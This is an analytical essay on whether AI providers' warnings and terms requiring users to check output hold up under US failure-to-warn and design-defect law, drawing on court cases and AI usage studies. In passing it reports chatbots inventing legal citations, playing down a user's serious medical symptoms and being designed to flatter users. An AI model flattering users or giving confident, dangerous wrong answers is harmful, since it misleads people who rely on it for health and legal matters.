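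Evidence suggests that experienced users supervise agents differently rather than giving up on supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. How well this works depends on whether problems are visible in time, and the data don't show which interruptions prevented harm. In a sample of agents' actions across many customers, Anthropic's model classed only 0.8% as irreversible, so late intervention may often be good enough.

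### Professionals who should know better

Lawyers know how to check a citation and have good reason to, since they owe the court a duty of candour and a judge may fine them for getting it wrong. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions in which someone relied on AI-invented material, usually a case that doesn't exist. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025. It was 1,398 in early May 2026 and 2,184 by October 10, of which 1,492 were American, according to the software company Vaquill. That is roughly five new cases a day throughout 2026.

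Many of these people had no lawyer, but Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 10. Charlotin also lists judges and an arbitrator. In May 2026, after both a prosecutor and the trial judge had cited invented cases, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated the judge's order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

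The database can't show how often lawyers fail to check AI output, because nobody counts the filings they drafted with AI and checked properly, and there are probably far more of those. Confirming that a case exists takes a lawyer a minute or two, so the failures are evidence of neglect rather than inability. They also show that telling people to check achieves little on its own. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford notes that the problem has continued despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

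Some of the lawyers also had reason to be confident, because they used products made for legal research. Charlotin's entries include filings prepared with LexisNexis and CoCounsel. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found in 2025 that such tools invented or misstated material 17% to 33% of the time.

Expertise does help where the check takes skill. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though only seven programmers were in the advanced group. How often people used AI agents made no difference. Doctors may not do much better. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors using a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

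### When checking is cheap

Running a program takes seconds, and following a link to see whether a source exists is nearly as easy, but thinking of a test that would expose a mistake takes knowledge and time. Dissanayake's participants ran their programs, and in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden mistake they did at least one check beyond the compulsory test. In only 35 did a check produce evidence that could expose the mistake. One program added up a customer's charges and ignored refunds. Repeating the supplied example might never reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they recognised the mistake and 5.8 minutes on the ones where they missed it.

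Practice with feedback helped participants fix more hidden mistakes. The share they fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw which of their first three programs had failed, although their confidence hardly changed. Chatbot users seldom get this kind of feedback on the answers they receive.

Research on warnings, as Todkar summarises it, treats compliance as a sequence in which a person notices the warning, understands it and then acts. Neither he nor Denecke and Gabarron varied how much work it took to act, which matters most for a duty to check. The closest comparison is in Anthropic's usage data, where users reject 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Effort may explain some of this gap, since a plan comes once and in ordinary language while commands come by the dozen. But plans also give people more to disagree with, so effort can't explain all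 of it.

Better tools can make checking faster without making it more reliable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. Software that does the checking itself looks more promising, as the 89% figure for Claude Code suggests. It may also help with court filings, and in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson ask whether automatic checks could spare judges some of the work.

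Models are also making fewer mistakes, which reduces harm but may make users less vigilant. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 answers in 1,000 wrong and its users catch 40 of them, so 60 get through. A better model gets only 20 wrong, but its users, expecting good answers, catch just two. Eighteen mistakes now get through, 70% fewer than before, so the better model is the better product. But users catch 10% of the mistakes instead of 40%, so a term that relies on their checking protects them less than before.

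### Which conditions people cannot meet

The evidence is strongest that hardly anyone, programmers included, can reliably check and approve an agent's actions one by one through a long session, and more experience with agents doesn't seem to fix this. People can probably decide in advance what an agent may access or change, read a short plan and keep a backup, so a term that asked only for these things would be reasonable for most users.

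A person without medical training usually cannot tell whether a health answer is right if it goes beyond common knowledge. She can rule out some bad advice, particularly about familiar complaints, and she can take the answer to a doctor. If the terms require her to catch the error herself, she cannot meet that condition, though a pharmacist could. The same probably holds for tax or contract answers that look fine to someone who doesn't know the rules, but experiments have not yet established this, so it remains an inference from health.

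Whether users can check AI-written code depends on their skill. An advanced programmer can test a short function and will find many of the mistakes, but a beginner who asks an agent for a working program mostly can't check the result. Most people could perhaps meet the condition of reading the terms, but almost nobody does.

Lawyers can check that a cited case exists, even if they often fail to. People representing themselves usually can too, by searching for the case online. It is much harder to tell whether the case supports the argument ChatGPT has based on it, and a litigant without legal training may have no affordable way to find out.

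## When is a warning good enough in law?

If a user could not have checked the answer that harmed her, the provider may still escape liability by showing that it warned her adequately. American courts address this in failure-to-warn claims, in which an injured person argues that a company knew or should have known of a danger in its product and did not adequately warn her. AI providers nearly always give some warning, so the dispute will usually be about whether it was adequate.

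### What the injured person must prove

Bowbeer, Lumish and Cohen (2000), in *Warning! Failure to Read this Article May Be Hazardous*, a paper for lawyers who defend manufacturers, break a failure-to-warn claim into three steps. First, the maker must have had a duty to warn of a danger in some foreseeable use of the product. Second, it must have breached that duty by giving no warning or an inadequate one. Third, the breach must have caused the injury, which usually means that the person would have acted differently after a proper warning.

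Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It is not binding until a court adopts it. Under section 2(c), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and leaving them out makes the product "not reasonably safe". Some states call this strict liability, but Bowbeer and colleagues argue that a test of reasonableness is really a negligence test. An injured user can also claim negligence directly, which helps because lawyers still dispute whether a chatbot is a product.

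The duty covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. OpenAI knows that millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health, so stating that it does not intend ChatGPT for diagnosis doesn't end its duty to warn people who ask for a diagnosis. The injury has to be foreseeable too. Courts hold manufacturers to the knowledge of experts in their field, and according to *The Manufacturer's Duty to Warn of Dangers*, an older law review note, courts have also required them to warn of dangers they learn about after the sale. A provider that reads a new study of its chatbot's medical errors would have trouble claiming it didn't know about them.

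There is no duty to warn of an obvious danger. A man who fell from a ladder in Massachusetts lost his case because he had testified that the ladder shook every time he used it. Providers could similarly argue that everyone now knows chatbots make mistakes. But a person can know of a danger without knowing how serious it is. In 1958, a Missouri court held that a warning that paint could cause blindness was still needed, even though it was common knowledge that paint hurts the eyes. Most users probably know that ChatGPT gets things wrong, but far fewer would expect it to tell someone with an emergency to wait a day.

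### What courts look for

A warning has to catch a reasonably careful user's attention and give her a fair idea of the nature and extent of the danger. Bowbeer and colleagues list seven factors, taken from the lawyer James Sales. The warning should be conspicuous, use symbols where they help, convey the particular risk, appear where the user will see it, be clear, and cover the product's various uses. The maker's own marketing must not undermine it.

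Courts have found warnings inadequate because they were printed on the back of a bottle's label, readable only through the bottle, or at the bottom of the narrow side of a can. A warning that appears only in usage terms is harder to find than either, because few people open the terms. The warning line that chatbots display near the text box is much easier to find.

A warning must also convey how serious the danger is. A Florida court faulted a floor cleaner's label for calling the vapour "harmful" when breathing it could kill. FindLaw's *Legally Adequate Warning Labels* notes that the Restatement offers no objective criteria for adequacy and that a jury usually decides the question. The maker only has to give a warning that a reasonably prudent manufacturer would give, not the best possible one.

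### Vague advice

In March 1972, George Burch was laying floor tiles in his kitchen with an extremely flammable adhesive. The label warned of the danger and told users not to apply the adhesive "near fire or flame" and to have "adequate ventilation". Burch read the label carefully. He opened the windows, turned on fans and an air conditioner and looked for flames, but he did not think of the pilot light in the gas stove. Fifteen or twenty minutes later the vapour exploded and burned him badly.

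In *Burch v. Amsterdam Corporation* (1976), the trial judge ruled for the seller of a flammable adhesive because the label met federal requirements. A majority of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed, holding that the federal rules set only a minimum. It reasoned that an ordinary user might not realise that "near fire or flame" included a pilot light, or that the vapour could ignite as well as the adhesive, so a jury should decide whether the warning was adequate.

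Judge Reilly dissented, arguing that even an unsophisticated user knows a pilot light is there to ignite gas. If the seller had to mention pilot lights, he argued, it would also have to list pipes, cigars, candles and sparks from light switches, in print so small that few people would read it. The majority ruled only that a judge could not declare the label adequate without a trial, not that the label was inadequate.

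*Murray v. Wilson Oak Flooring Co Inc* (1973), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, depended on the meaning of the word "near" on the labels of a can of adhesive. Frederick Murray had studied the labels, which mentioned pilot lights, and he knew that some were lit. He spread the adhesive within about four feet of a water heater behind a closed door, and within seven or eight feet of the kitchen stove. The jury awarded him $20,429, but the trial judge overturned the verdict because Murray had known about the flames. The appeals court reinstated it. The president of the flooring company had taken "near" to cover the entire house, and the court thought a reasonable person would disagree. In earlier cases, the same court had ruled against experienced carpenters who brought adhesive within eighteen inches or three feet of a pilot light.

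ChatGPT's on-screen notice asks users to check important information, but "important" is as vague as "near", and a user can check only what she recognises as important. If the account given by Winters, the man with the blood clots, is accurate, ChatGPT played down his last symptom, which gave him a reason to think the answer didn't need checking.

A company's own better warning can be strong evidence against it. In a 1981 Massachusetts Appeals Court case, there was evidence that the maker of a flammable cement sold it elsewhere under other names, with labels telling people to "extinguish all flames and pilot lights". This suggests that the more specific warning was feasible. Anthropic is in a similar position, because its terms warn that an answer can be wrong even when its detail makes it look right, and it could put that sentence on the screen.

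### Instructions nobody can follow

Manufacturers generally owe users both warnings and instructions, and neither replaces the other. *The Manufacturer's Duty to Warn of Dangers* reports that most courts do not accept instructions for safe use as a warning if they fail to reveal the danger. OpenAI's rule that users must evaluate output would, on its own, be such an instruction, but OpenAI also states that output may be inaccurate, which is at least a general warning.

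An instruction that people cannot follow does nothing to reduce the danger. The best-known judicial statement of this is in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products*, an asbestos case the Fifth Circuit decided in 1973. Clarence Borel had installed insulation for more than thirty years and developed a fatal lung disease. Some manufacturers had eventually put cautions on their products, including advice to avoid breathing the dust. The court called this advice "black humor" because insulation workers had no way to avoid the dust. It also faulted the labels because they gave no indication that the dust could kill, and upheld the verdict against the manufacturers.

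The court reasoned that a worker is entitled to decide for himself whether a product's benefits justify the risk. An honest warning would have let Borel look for other work or demand protective equipment, even though he could not have followed the advice about dust while doing his job normally. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot user who cannot evaluate a diagnosis. She cannot act on an instruction to check it, but if she is told that the chatbot sometimes misses emergencies, she can decide to see a doctor instead.

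Courts don't always fault a label for being impractical when they could. In *Gonzalez v. Virginia-Carolina Chemical Company* (Eastern District of South Carolina, 1965), a crop-dusting pilot crashed after a toxic defoliant overcame him. The label advised people to avoid inhaling the dust, which must have been difficult for a crop duster. But the court held the label inadequate because it did not mention the cumulative effect of inhalation and skin contact. The law review note suggests that the label arguably implied the danger and that the court may have wanted to place the cost on the party better able to bear it.

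### People who cannot read the warning

The leading case on readers who may not understand a warning is the First Circuit's *Hubbard-Hall Chemical Company v. Silverman* (1965). Two farm workers from Puerto Rico died in August 1959 after a day of dusting crops in Taunton, Massachusetts, with parathion, a highly poisonous insecticide. The label warned that the dust could be fatal if swallowed, inhaled or absorbed through the skin, and it prescribed gloves, goggles and a mask. One of the men could read some English, and the other could read none.

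The jury found that the manufacturer had not taken reasonable care to warn the men, and the First Circuit let the verdict stand. The company should have foreseen that farm labourers with limited education and reading ability would use its product, and a jury could fault a label that had no skull and crossbones or similar symbol. The federal government had approved the label, but that did not settle whether the warning was adequate under Massachusetts law. The farmer testified that he had told the men they could die without masks, but he was a defendant too, and the jury was free to disbelieve him. Judge Aldrich, who agreed with the result, added that the manufacturer should have to prove that users already knew of a danger, because the law requires warnings on the assumption that they don't.

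The California Supreme Court took a narrower view of language in *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.* (1993). In 1986 a mother who could read only Spanish gave children's aspirin to her baby, who was not yet four months old. The package warned in English of Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can follow a viral infection and that studies had linked to aspirin. The baby developed Reye's syndrome and suffered severe brain damage. The manufacturer knew that Hispanic families bought the product, and it advertised in Spanish.

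The court ruled for the manufacturer. Federal and state rules required warnings only in English, and the judges thought legislators were better placed to decide whether to require other languages. People in the United States spoke more than 148 languages, and a leaflet in all of them might be so large that nobody could find the right part. The mother had not asked anyone to translate the label, although others in her household could have.

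The court expressly limited its decision to nonprescription drugs, and neither of its main reasons applies well to a chatbot. It deferred to detailed rules that prescribe the wording on an aspirin packet, but no federal code prescribes the wording of warnings about chatbots' false answers. It also cited the burden of translation, which is not great for a product that already answers in Spanish when someone writes in Spanish. Even in their own language, some users may not understand a warning. A thirteen-year-old may read every word of OpenAI's terms and still not know what evaluating output involves.

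### When a plain warning is enough

Manufacturers have a strong precedent in the Fourth Circuit's *Hood v. Ryobi America Corporation* (1999). Wilson Hood bought a power saw with at least seven warnings, on the saw and in the manual, against using it without its blade guards. He unscrewed the guards when they got in the way of a cut, then kept using the saw without them for another twenty minutes. The blade flew off, severed part of his thumb and cut his leg. Hood had read the manual and most of the labels, but he thought the guards were there only to keep fingers and clothing away from the blade. He argued that the company should have told him the blade could come off.

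The court disagreed. Maryland law does not require an "encyclopedic" warning, and Hood would have avoided the injury if he had followed the warnings he received. Adding detail also has drawbacks beyond the cost of printing, because a label that covers every possible accident becomes too long to read. Bressler's *The Warning Claim in an Arizona Products Liability Action* describes the more common judicial view that a warning costs so little that the balance almost always favours giving one. By the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, that view overlooks how each added line makes the rest of the label less likely to be read.

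Providers' best argument on warnings is probably that OpenAI's exclusion of diagnosis resembles Ryobi's rule about guards, because anyone can obey it and OpenAI need not list every illness that ChatGPT might miss. But the court relied on facts that would be hard to match. Hood was hurt only after he took the saw apart, and he could point to only one similar accident, about fifteen years earlier, among thousands of saws. The court concluded that nearly everyone left the guards on, whereas many people plainly do ask ChatGPT about symptoms.

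The comparison is even weaker for a duty to check. The court described Ryobi's warnings as "easy to understand and obey" and contrasted them with vaguer advice in an earlier Maryland case, such as to keep one's fingers out of the blade's path. Leaving a guard in place takes no skill. An instruction to confirm a drug dose independently is also easy to understand, but many people cannot obey it.

### The presumption that people heed warnings

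Even if a warning was inadequate, the injured person has to show that a better one would have changed what happened. This is hard to prove because it concerns something that never took place. Many states therefore use a heeding presumption, which assumes that people follow adequate warnings and can help either side.

Under the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and follow it, and a product that is safe when they do is not defective. This rule favours manufacturers, but courts derived from it a matching presumption for injured people. If the maker gave no adequate warning, the court presumes that the person would have followed one. If the maker produces evidence to the contrary, the presumption disappears and the injured person has to prove causation in the ordinary way.

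A maker can produce such evidence by showing that the person already knew of the risk, would not have noticed a warning, or habitually ignored warnings. One New Jersey driver fell asleep at the wheel and was thrown from his jeep. He argued that the makers should have warned him about driving without a seat belt with the soft top on and the doors off. He lost because the sun visor already carried an instruction to wear a seat belt at all times, and he admitted that he rarely wore one.

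Unlike jeep makers, chatbot providers have a record of what a user was told and how the user responded. If that record contains ten suggestions to see a doctor, all ignored, the provider will argue that an eleventh would have made no difference. The record can also help the user. Winters's conversations, for example, should show whether the disclaimers really became rarer.

People who never read a warning have difficulty challenging it. In *Henry v. General Motors*, a federal appeals court applying Georgia law ruled against an illiterate man who saw a warning but did not read it, holding that his reason for not reading it did not matter. In Vermont, a person who did not read a label may still argue that it was too inconspicuous to draw a careful person's attention, although the town that made this argument failed to prove it. Vermont's approach is better for users who never opened the terms,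 because it lets them object to where the provider put the warning, but they would still have to account for the notice on the screen.

Montana's Supreme Court rejected both presumptions, and Bowbeer and colleagues read the newer Restatement as abandoning them too. They point out that research on labels gives little support to the idea that people reliably obey them. That research weakens the seller's presumption at least as much as the injured person's, and chatbot providers may know better than anyone how seldom users check. So the outcome of an AI case could depend a good deal on which state's law applies.

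### Promotion that undercuts a warning

A maker's own marketing can weaken an adequate warning. In *Ramirez* the California Supreme Court left open whether a company would be liable to someone who relied on a misleading Spanish advertisement and could not read the English warning. Justice Mosk wrote separately to emphasise this, arguing that an advertisement that praises a drug's benefits to people who read only Spanish is misleading unless the company also takes reasonable steps to warn them of the risks before they use it.

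Microsoft's terms for its Copilot assistant described it as being "for entertainment purposes only", although Microsoft promotes it as a help with everyday tasks and work. Taken literally, the clause was as easy to obey as Ryobi's rule, since a user had only to avoid relying on Copilot for anything serious. But hardly anyone could have thought that Microsoft meant it, and the company came close to admitting that it did not when it responded to questions in April 2026 by calling the clause legacy language. The clause also mentioned no danger, so even a person who read it would not have learned that Copilot can give false answers.

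The most important test of whether promotion can undermine a warning may come from lawsuits by the states. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true. If the states prove them, OpenAI will find it harder to argue in private suits that a line of warning below the chat window was enough, because the company would also have told users that ChatGPT was safe.

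A chatbot's answers can also undercut its warning. ChatGPT may display a general notice about mistakes just below a fluent, personal answer that expresses no doubt. Courts developed the rule on promotion for advertisements and sales talk, so an injured user would have to persuade them that a chatbot's answers count in the same way.

### What "AI can make mistakes" leaves out

The notice "AI can make mistakes" is short, clear and well placed, but it does not tell users how often errors happen, on which subjects, how serious the results can be, or that a wrong answer may look just like a right one. By the reasoning in *Burch*, it has the same flaw as a warning that mentions fire but not the pilot light. It may well be adequate for a question about a museum's opening hours, where the user can guess the consequences of a mistake. For health questions, it has the same weakness that the Florida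 court found in the word "harmful".

A more specific notice for someone who reports new leg or groin pain might read: "This assistant cannot examine you, and it sometimes tells people to wait when they need emergency care. Your symptom can be a sign of a blood clot, which can kill. Call a doctor today, whatever the answer below says." This names the danger and how serious it is, and a person without medical training can follow it without having to judge whether the answer is right.

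The Fourth Circuit's worry about clutter has less force here because software can show a warning only to the people it concerns. But the provider's system must first recognise the topic, and one that misses the sign of a clot when it answers may also fail to show the warning. If it shows an urgent notice for every headache, people will learn to ignore the notices.

Winters would also face the objection that anyone can write a perfect warning after the accident. A federal court in Kansas held in a tyre case that an injured person must do more than draft a warning about the danger that hurt him. He must show that the warning would have been adequate and that the maker could have communicated it. The experiments on general disclaimers would help Winters little. He would need evidence that specific warnings work better, or he could ask for a broader one, such as a notice on every answer about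 a new symptom that the chatbot may miss an emergency.

In 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a case against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company, over whether it told users clearly enough that the chatbot's answers could be false. The authority closed the case without finding a breach after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings. The decision shows that a regulator can treat an unclear warning about false answers as a consumer protection matter, but it does not settle how specific such a warning has to be.

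## Can a warning make up for an unsafe design?

An adequate warning does not always protect the maker from liability. Even if the warning was adequate, the injured person can claim that the design was defective because a reasonable alternative would have been safer. The maker will answer that she would not have been hurt if she had obeyed the warning. The leading American summary of product law accepted that answer in 1965 but rejected it in 1998.

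### From comment j to comment l

Courts often rely on the explanatory comments that the American Law Institute prints under each section of its Restatements. Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) made sellers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products. Under comment j to that section, a product is not defective if it is safe for people who follow its warning. This comment is the source of the seller's half of the heeding presumption. Read literally, it would let a company leave the guard off a saw if it printed "keep your fingers away from the blade" on it. Silverglate, in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts*, calls the comment a "foothold" for manufacturers.

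*Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (Twerski and Henderson, 2009) explains that the drafters of section 402A had in mind almost entirely manufacturing defects, where one copy of a product comes out wrong. They were probably not thinking of saws without guards. Hardly any cases about a maker's deliberate design choices reached juries in the 1960s and early 1970s. When such cases did reach juries, courts found that they had to ask whether the choice was reasonable.

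The *Restatement (Third)*, whose lead drafters were Twerski and Henderson, takes the opposite position in comment l to section 2. If a maker can reasonably design a risk out of a product, it must do so and may not rely on a warning that leaves "a significant residuum" of the risk. The comment's reasons are that a warning may never reach the user, and that a user who sees it may be inattentive or have little motive to obey.

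The comment's own example adds a reason that matters more for AI, which is that people may be unable to do what a warning requires. A garbage truck carries large red notices telling workers to keep their hands and feet away from the compactor. A worker jumping onto the back step loses his balance, and the blade severs his foot. He had not misread the notices and had every reason to obey them, but nobody can promise never to slip. Under the comment, the notices do not stop him from claiming that the truck needed a guard.

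Comment l also protects manufacturers, because an adequate warning will normally be enough if no safer design is reasonably available. The injured person has to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, a requirement that Silverglate describes as friendly to manufacturers.

### The tyre that exploded

The best-known case applying the new rule is the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez, who had changed about a thousand tyres, was trying to fit a 16-inch Goodrich tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel. He thought the sizes matched because a 16-inch tyre had just come off that wheel. The wheel's maker had put the size in small letters on the inner side, and dirt covered them. When Martinez leaned over the tyre to inflate it, it exploded and the wheel struck his head.

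Goodrich had attached a red and yellow label with a picture of a worker thrown into the air. It warned mechanics of severe injury or death and told them never to mount a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim or lean over a tyre while inflating it. Martinez had seen the label and did not claim that it was inadequate. He argued that Goodrich should have built a stronger tyre.

A tyre grips its wheel with the bead, a loop of steel wire inside the rubber. Goodrich wound this bead from parallel wires, like tape on a roll, and joined the ends in a splice. Martinez's expert, a metallurgical engineer, testified that the bead tended to break if the splice was the last part to settle into place. A bead wound by computer from a single thicker wire had no splice. Goodrich's own expert said that on a mismatched wheel the spliced bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch, and the single-wire bead not until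 at least 130.

Goodyear had used a single wire in some light truck tyres since 1977, and General Tire had used one since 1982 in the same type of tyre as Martinez's. Goodrich adopted it for some of its tyres in 1991, a year after making the tyre that hurt Martinez. One of the companies that later merged into Goodrich had known since at least 1976 that the mismatch caused explosions. According to its records, it ran a test that year to gather evidence for lawsuits.

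The jury held Goodrich alone responsible and awarded $5.5 million in compensation, plus punitive damages. The trial court deducted an earlier settlement with the wheel's makers from the compensation, and an appeals court struck out the punitive damages. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the rest by five votes to four.

Goodrich had relied on comment j, but the majority refused to adopt it because people so often fail to follow basic warnings. The majority held that a warning is one of the factors a jury weighs when deciding whether a design was reasonably safe. One of Goodrich's engineers had conceded at trial that design matters more than warnings, because people may miss a warning but will always encounter the design.

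Goodrich also argued that the stronger bead was no safer overall, because a mismatched tyre that survived mounting would blow out on the road. The court accepted that an alternative design fails if it creates equal or greater dangers, but neither of Goodrich's witnesses could name anyone hurt in such a blowout.

Justice Hecht, who wrote the dissent, also thought comment j was wrong and comment l "about right", but he disagreed with the majority about how much risk remained. Only one other person had ever claimed an injury from a tyre with a label like Goodrich's, although the industry had made thousands of such tyres and more than thirty million 16.5-inch wheels. A stronger bead would have made an explosion less likely, but a mechanic could still have caused one by adding more air. Anyone who followed the label would have avoided the injury altogether. Hecht concluded that no significant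 risk remained and that the judges should have decided the case for Goodrich themselves. He also objected that careful customers would pay higher prices to compensate careless ones, and he thought the wheel's makers were more to blame than Goodrich because they had hidden its size.

The justices also disagreed about which precautions Martinez could have taken. Three of those on the label needed equipment. Witnesses differed over whether the shop's broken mounting machine could have held the tyre, and there was no evidence that the shop had a safety cage or an extension hose. The majority relied on this when it upheld the jury's finding that Martinez had not been careless. Hecht replied that Martinez needed no equipment to avoid leaning over the tyre, and on that one instruction his argument is stronger than the majority's.

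His reading would still give AI providers little help with terms that require users to check the AI's work. He would accept a warning in place of a safer design when the warning is clear, effective and easy to follow, and accidents are rare among people who receive it. Only one or two of the thousands of mechanics were injured, whereas Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

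### Where courts follow the rule

In *Martinez* the majority wrote that courts had "overwhelmingly rejected" comment j. Massachusetts had rejected it by 1978, in the case behind the garbage truck example. Similarly, under the European Union's 2024 product liability directive, a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

Some judges still follow reasoning much like comment j's. Wilson Hood, who took the guards off his saw, also brought a design claim, and the Fourth Circuit rejected it in 1999. It held that Maryland law does not require a maker to predict that a buyer will violate clear and simple safety warnings. A provider whose terms ban a use outright would do best before such a court, but the provider would still have to show that its ban was as clear and as easy to obey as Ryobi's warnings.

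Courts that reject comment j still consider warnings. In *Hansen v. Sunnyside Products* (1997), a case about a household cleaner containing a dangerous acid, a California appeals court asked how anyone could judge the risk of a power saw or a garden pesticide without considering its directions. The court reasoned that if jurors had to ignore warnings, useful products that are safe when used as directed would disappear from shops.

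When the court decided *Martinez*, the Texas Legislature had already required injured people to prove there was a safer alternative, although that statute did not apply to the case. The Texas Supreme Court has since moved some way towards Hecht's view. Hecht, by then chief justice, wrote the majority opinion in *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak*, in which a worker had died after others moved a fully raised lift despite its warning labels. The court found some evidence of a safer design but overturned the verdict because the danger was obvious and hardly anyone had used the lift that way.

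States also differ over what the injured person must prove. Twerski and Henderson found that the overwhelming majority let a design claim reach the jury only with plausible proof of a reasonable alternative design. They were assessing the success of their own rule, but they reviewed the case law to do it. California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, is easier on the injured person. She can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or by showing that the design caused her injury, unless the maker then proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, use the consumer expectations test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

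### Weighing the risk against the cost

Twerski and Henderson say they tried to put Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence into plain words. Under it, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that would cost less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Courts seldom use actual figures, but invented ones show how a warning fits into the comparison.

Suppose a company sells ten million units of a product. Without a warning, one unit in 100,000 causes an accident, and the average injury costs $500,000. That makes 100 accidents and an expected loss of $50 million. The company prints a warning that prevents the accident whenever someone follows it. It could also change the design, at a total cost of $10 million, and so remove 90% of the loss that the warning leaves. If *h* is the share of people who heed the warning, the change is worth making when

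$50 million × (1 − *h*) × 0.9 > $10 million.

| Share who heed the warning | Loss the warning leaves | Loss the new design prevents | Worth $10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $2.5 million | $2.25 million | No |
| 78% | $11 million | $9.9 million | Roughly even |
| 60% | $20 million | $18 million | Yes |
| 14% | $43 million | $38.7 million | Yes, nearly four times over |

The product and the danger are the same in every row. On this test, the law requires the new design once fewer than about 78% of people heed the warning. The last row uses the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused.

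If only 60% of users follow a warning, the company can improve the warning. Larger type or a better picture may get more people to notice it, and if the share who follow it rises to 95%, the company can keep its old design. This works when people are able to follow an instruction but overlook it. It does not work when they cannot meet the condition, because no label can raise the share who comply above the share who are able to. If only one user in five can tell whether a medical answer is right, at most 20% can do the checking a provider relies on, however prominently it asks. A warning is therefore a weaker defence to a design claim when its condition is harder to meet.

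The figures leave out a lot. Jurors do not value a death the way they value a repair, and a company rarely knows in advance how many people will follow a warning. AI providers may be an exception on the second point, since they can measure how often users reject a request or open a source.

### What a safer AI system would look like

To use the rule against a provider, an injured person has to name a different design that the provider could reasonably have adopted. The National Law Review reports that plaintiffs suing OpenAI complain of missing safety features and a "sycophantic design", meaning that ChatGPT tends to agree with and flatter its users. *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant* (2026), by the plaintiffs' firm AWKO Law, lists safety features such as age-based limits, prompts to call a crisis line and limits on emotional intensity.

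Those suits mostly concern suicide and delusion. For wrong answers and wrong actions, the likely candidates are:

- linking each claim to the source that supports it;
- refusing some requests, or referring the user to a professional;
- checking users' ages;
- pausing before an action that nobody can undo;
- giving an agent fewer permissions, so that it can draft an email but not send it.

Some of these still depend on the user. A link to a source helps only people who open and understand it, and the clearer display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested did little to improve accuracy. A pause that ends with a request for approval brings back the habit of approving everything. By the reasoning of Goodrich's engineer, measures that work whether or not anybody pays attention, such as withholding a permission from the agent, are stronger candidates.

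The automatic check in Claude Code is the clearest example so far of such a design. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and Anthropic has made it the default, which is strong evidence that it is practical. A competitor that still relied on users to approve each command might have to explain, as Goodrich did, why it had not adopted a safer design that others were already using. An injured person would still have to show that the check suited the competitor's product and would have blocked the command that caused the injury.

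Providers also replace their models every few months, so there are regularly safer designs to compare with the older ones. OpenAI says its newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional care, which raises the question of whether it could have improved the older one in time for Winters, the man with the blood clots. The answer may well be no, because courts in most states judge a design by what was possible when the company supplied it. Courts also differ on whether to admit such evidence. The Texas court let the jury hear about Goodrich's later change of bead, while federal courts generally exclude later improvements as proof of a defect.

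A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so proving that a different model would have prevented the harm requires comparing how often each model gives dangerous answers. Suppose testers replay a user's conversation 100 times on the old version and get 40 dangerous answers, then replay it 100 times on a version with one safety change and get 10. If the change never turns a safe answer into a dangerous one, it removes three of every four dangerous answers. A court could then find that the change would more probably than not have prevented the injury. Only the provider is likely to have the old version, so the injured person would need a court order to run the test.

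### Usefulness and general purpose

Providers can reasonably object that safer designs make the product worse for everyone else. The calculation above counted only the $10 million cost of the new design. If the change also causes each of the ten million users $2 worth of annoyance or delay, its total cost is $30 million. It is then worth making only if fewer than a third of people heed the warning. If 60% heed it, the company may keep its old design.

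In *Martinez* the court held that a maker need not destroy a product's usefulness to make it safe. ChatGPT could avoid every medical error by refusing every medical question, but some of the people who ask have no doctor to turn to. Refusing may hurt them less than it seems, since the chatbots that Bean and colleagues tested did not help people choose what to do, though newer models may be more helpful. Checking ages also has drawbacks, because the provider must collect documents or photographs from adults or guess ages from how people write.

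Refusing to devise a treatment plan for symptoms that no doctor has diagnosed is easier to defend than refusing to discuss symptoms at all, which would make the chatbot less useful to millions of people. The narrower refusal would affect far fewer users, and by his lawyers' account it might have kept Winters out of the recliner. A software provider can change what happens in one situation and leave the rest alone, which a tyre maker cannot do.

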